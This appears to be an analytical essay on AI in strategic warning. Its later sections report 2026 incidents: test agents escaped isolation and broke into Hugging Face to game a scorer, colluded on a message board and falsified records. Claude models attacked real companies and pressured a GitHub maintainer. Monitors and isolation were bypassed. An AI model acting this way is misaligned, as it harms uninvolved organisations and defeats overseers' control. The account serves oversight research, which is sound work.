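None of these experiments required a model to predict where an attack would come. The gambles involved no enemy, the hiding places were interchangeable, and Payne's leaders chose how hard to strike rather than where. None compared a staff that used a model with one that did not, which is the comparison a ministry considering such a system would most want to see. The newest models in the games and wargames date from late 2025, so the results may not hold for the models that staffs can use in late 2026. Newer models might reason better about opponents, or they might make even more of the same errors as one another if the trend that Kim and colleagues found continues.

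It would be difficult to test how well language models predict where an attack will come. Their training data includes accounts of Pearl Harbor and the Ardennes, so a question about either would test recall, even with the names changed. Researchers could write the intelligence files for an invented war, or ask about real fronts and wait to see where the attack comes. They would need to ask for a probability for each axis of attack and weight errors by what the defender would lose. A staff of human officers would have to answer the same questions for comparison, since even a defender with perfect judgment is often in the wrong place.

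## AI-assisted warning and the unexpected targets AI agents reached in 2026

Without direct tests, the argument over AI in warning rests mostly on past surprises and on reasoning about what such systems can know. In 2026, AI agents added a different kind of evidence when they broke into systems that neither the agents' developers nor the systems' owners had expected them to reach. These agents are language models with tools that let them act on computers over many steps.

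### The case for AI in warning

The main argument for giving analysts AI is that they cannot read everything. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) wrote *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They point out that analysts work under time pressure, can process only so many sources by hand, and sometimes do not know that a relevant source exists. Software could watch troop movements around the clock and flag anomalies in countries that few analysts follow.

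The two uses they find most promising are tracking signs of conflict with more kinds of data and setting out possible consequences straight after a shock. Neither would predict which road an enemy will take, but the point about attention also applies to the direction of an attack. Before the Ardennes attack, software could have shown Bradley all seven warning signs from the VIII Corps sector instead of one, but it could not have studied photographs from reconnaissance flights that nobody ordered.

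Balakrishnan and colleagues concede that no current system predicts geopolitical crises reliably. Wars are rare, records of them are inconsistent, and a single leader may decide on impulse. They propose an expensive programme to improve the data and eventually build a simulation that would run thousands of times to show how a conflict might start. In the meantime, they would have analysts treat a model's output as one data point to compare with others.

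Rhombus Power reportedly forecast the invasion of Ukraine, and Raven Sentry, a US military system, predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Because the Taliban attacked often, Raven Sentry's developers had many examples to learn from and could soon check each forecast. Military staff trying to forecast a single invasion have few examples, and they learn whether the forecast was right only when the invasion comes.

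### Brenner's objections

Brenner (2026), a former inspector general of the US National Security Agency, accepts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasts but argues that it will not eliminate strategic surprise. His first reason is that the necessary data are often missing. Closed countries such as North Korea are hard to spy on, secrecy rules keep agencies from pooling what they have, and opponents can use AI to produce false information.

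The military cases only partly support him. Before Pearl Harbor, software could not have analysed Japanese naval messages that nobody had decrypted, and at Kimmel's headquarters it would also have lacked the berth request. But Numa's team blamed the failure at the Gaza border on misinterpretation rather than missing data. Extra data can even mislead a defender about the direction of an attack, as intercepted messages from Russian units in Belarus misled the Ukrainians in 2022.

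Brenner also thinks it is dangerous to base predictions on the past. In 1962 the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days, because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything like that before. Brenner expects a system trained only on historical data to make the same error. Artificially generated training data would not help, because it imitates the statistics of the historical record.

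This is less clearly true of a language model, which was trained on accounts of many countries' gambles as well as Soviet habits. It could err the other way and overestimate how common bold attacks are, because authors write far more about the Ardennes than about quiet sectors where no attack came.

Brenner's third reason is that leaders with closed minds will ignore good advice. He cites Israel's military intelligence chief, who was certain in 1973 that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, and President Trump, who was certain that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. Stalin's dismissal of the Reichel papers supports the point. But in the same essay Brenner predicts that more advanced AI will be extremely persuasive. Such an AI might change a closed mind, but it might equally persuade a doubtful commander to defend the wrong sector.

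Some warnings never reach the people who might dismiss them, as when Halevi heard nothing of the Jericho Wall plan. A system that retrieved the plan and its history whenever someone reported a matching exercise might have helped. This is a modest use of AI that requires no forecasting.

### Does agreement make surprise likelier?

Brenner expects AI systems to compete and disagree, but adds that surprise would become more likely if the systems within a government agreed. He makes this point in one sentence and does not explain how agreement would have that effect. Agreement can make a staff too confident, but it does not make a forecast false, so the claim seems wrong if taken literally.

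Suppose three systems each forecast whether an attack will come through the valley or the hills, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three agree in 37 per cent of cases, and when they do, they are right about 93 per cent of the time. If they share all their errors, they always agree, and they are right 70 per cent of the time. When all three forecast the valley, a staff that wrongly assumes their errors are independent will put the chance of a mistake at about 7 per cent when it is 30 per cent, and will probably move its last brigade out of the hills.

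The experiments on shared errors suggest that agreement between models will be more common than Brenner expects, and worth less.

He gives a further reason for caution that better models would not remove. Governments react to each other's moves, whereas the weather doesn't react to a forecast. Handel's paradox is an example, and Brenner says that engineers can train AI to consider the paradox but not to eliminate it. The two-route game leads to the same conclusion. However, he grants that AI can work out how best to deploy limited forces against possible attacks. That may be its most useful contribution to the problem of direction. Tambe's airport software made such a calculation without predicting which door an attacker would choose.

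### Advice that agrees with the commander

Brenner's article also warns that AI will not end the politicisation of intelligence, in which analysts shape their findings to suit those in power. A language model could introduce a similar bias, because tuning it to give answers that people like can also teach it to agree with the user, a tendency called sycophancy. If a general writes that he expects an attack through a valley and asks for an assessment, the model may agree and add arguments for his view.

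Even a model with no tendency to please a commander can repeat his bias. If he expects an attack through a valley, the patrols he sends there may supply most of the model's reports, and he may ask how the enemy will attack through the valley without asking whether it will.

Staffs can test software for flattery more easily than they can test a colonel. They can ask the question once without mentioning the general's opinion, once with a note that he expects the valley, and once with a note that he expects the hills. If the model gives the hills a 20 per cent chance with the valley note and 45 per cent with the hills note, the 25-point difference measures how far it follows the general's opinion. The test would not reveal a bias in the patrol reports, which are the same each time, so the staff would still need to send patrols to the hills to check for one.

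### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had cut the agents off from the internet, except for an internal service that supplied software packages, and had meant to keep them apart. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions. They reached servers, credentials and some private data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By 19 July they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

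Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged it. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose they were. It supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an openly available model without any. The detection supports the case for AI monitoring, although the system detected an attack already under way and did not predict it. Commercial models then refused to help analyse the attack, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an openly available model on its own computers, and says it finished in hours what would usually take days.

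OpenAI's security team received its own alert on 19 July and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know this. They repaired the affected service, and the tests resumed. Like the Israeli officers who had never heard of Jericho Wall, they judged an incident without information their colleagues already had.

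The agents' motive took longer to establish. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test, and Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Five weeks later, investigators from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, concluded instead that the agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

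Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They already had a way to produce the answers, but their recorded reasoning shows that they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face to find records of other test runs that might show how to get past this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

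METR's finding deserves more weight than the July accounts because its investigators read the agents' reasoning. But they spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading of some 1,300 long transcripts to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. In its August account, OpenAI still names the search for solutions online as a primary cause. The motive may have varied from agent to agent.

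### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and believed this was true, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

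The models reached their targets largely by accident:

- The invented target of one test shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs Claude Opus 4.7 took the real company for the target and reached several hundred rows of its data.
- Claude Mythos 5 put software online that it had written to attack an invented company. The software ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security firm that the model did not know existed.
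- An internal research model could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one.

Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. The three models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 carried on. Mythos 5 noted early in its run that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack, but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped. Anthropic hopes that newer models are behaving better, but cautions that three incidents under different conditions cannot establish this.

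### Other targets

The Associated Press lists most of the cases below in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and an earlier version, Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. The Meta case comes from Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, and the Gemini and Medicare cases come from a weaker source, Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*

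| Date (2026) | Agents | Target | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Google's Gemini | Three companies | Google acknowledged it |
| 28 May and 9 June | Unconfirmed, but similar to OpenAI's | Library and Archives Canada (attempts apparently failed) | Transluce, an outside research group, reported it on 28 September |
| June | An OpenAI research agent | Australian Medicare statistics portal | Public in September |
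| 18 July | Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | A Philadelphia police site, which received a false murder tip | Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October |
| Summer | Claude Mythos 5, under test by the UK AI Security Institute | A person maintaining code on GitHub | Anthropic disclosed it on 23 October |
| By August | A Meta model | Another company's internal systems | Meta confirmed a press report |
| By September | Apparently OpenAI's | The US Education Department's civil rights office (attempt failed) | Transluce reported it on 25 September |

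Press accounts of the Australian case differ in how serious they make it sound. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes an agent hacking a national healthcare database while doing research. Tribune Online says the agent accessed a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Such a portal would normally hold less sensitive data than patients' records, so the word "hacked" does not show how much harm was possible. In both accounts, a research task led an agent into a government health system.

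In the British test, Mythos 5 had to break into a simulated network. The Institute had expected it to attack the simulated computers, but when its first attempts failed, it turned to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It invented identities to pressure the person in charge of the project into accepting harmful software. Anthropic found that telling the model it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people did little to stop it.

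Such cases are probably a small and unrepresentative part of the total. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 public incidents kept by Manifold Security, which sells AI security. The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause. An agent that entered a system and left unnoticed would not be on the list, just as attacks that never came are missing from Whaley's.

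### Where the developers had put their safeguards

OpenAI misjudged direction in a way that resembles the military cases. It had put its strongest safeguards on customer products, where it expected misuse. It monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not in the tests that the July attack came from. It had also deliberately made the tested models less likely to refuse, because a model that declines to attack does not show what it could do. Anthropic ran its tests without its usual misuse filters for the same reason, and wrote that a range containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk".

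Like Bradley in the Ardennes, the developers took a calculated risk but planned for too small an attack. They had relied on isolating the tests, and where that isolation failed or had never been complete, they had few other safeguards. OpenAI later found that its normal product setup could cut models' tendency to compromise systems in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This suggests the danger was greatest where the company had the fewest safeguards.

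OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company improved its monitors after the attack to recognise exactly this behaviour, so the claim does not show that the monitors available in early July would have caught the agents. Nor does it show that anyone would have acted on the alarm. A better test will be an incident of a kind that the monitors' designers have not seen.

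### Mirror-imaging an AI system

Companies usually expect attacks from criminals after money or governments after secrets. Neither expectation would have prepared Hugging Face for hundreds of AI agents trying to find out how a test was marked. Even people who study AI systems closely did not expect it, and one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had come as a surprise.

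The agents' aim was familiar, since students also cheat in examinations. Mirror-imaging fails here because of how far the agents were willing to go. A student who already had the answers would not break into another institution to learn whether the examiner checked the working, and would worry about prison. Anthropic says a human participant would probably have realised, from the lengths Mythos 5 went to in putting its software online, that this was no longer an exercise. A defender who asks whether an attack is worth the trouble assumes that trouble deters the attacker, but an agent told to solve a task may keep trying for as long as it has computing time.

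Agents also differed from each other. METR found that of 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Others wrote that it was unethical and stayed out, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The investigators found that agents often knew they were exceeding their task, but joined because it would help the others. It would therefore be risky to forecast from a single agent's conduct, much as the opinions of Saad or Rundstedt were a poor guide to what Hamas or Germany would do.

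Developers can read much of the reasoning their agents write down, an advantage no general had over Hitler, but in July nobody was reading it in time. The written reasoning may also become less reliable, since agents in the attack studied ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. The investigators found only small tests of falsification, which the agents intended to fool the scorer rather than people.

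The victims cannot read the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face did not know that a test was under way, whereas OpenAI knew which exercises its agents had and which ones no model had ever solved. The unsolved exercises made up 198 of the 898, and 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. A developer could therefore have asked what an agent with an impossible task would try to get, and who had it, much as an analyst could use tide tables to work out when a fleet could land at Inchon. This would have pointed to the scorer, the records of earlier tests and the companies that stored them.

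A later experiment fits this reasoning, though the account is second-hand. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian article that draws on BleepingComputer, the research company Trajectory Labs told agents in October to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, which owns the problem collection. Epoch noticed and set up a channel for them to write to its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and found the real site. Epoch could not confirm which model was involved, but Trajectory Labs identified it as Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

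Nobody has shown that an agent in 2026 picked a target because its defenders thought the target safe. The agents went where a task or an open connection led them, and in several cases the connection was open only because someone had set up a test badly. Nobody has identified any long-term aims in these agents either, so they are weak evidence about a rogue AI that planned against its defenders. But the OpenAI agents tried to work out what an overseer would look for and how to get past it. They imagined a stricter scorer than the real one and attacked a company to learn about a check that did not exist. An agent that reasoned the same way about a security team, and judged it correctly, could look for the line of attack the team had dismissed.
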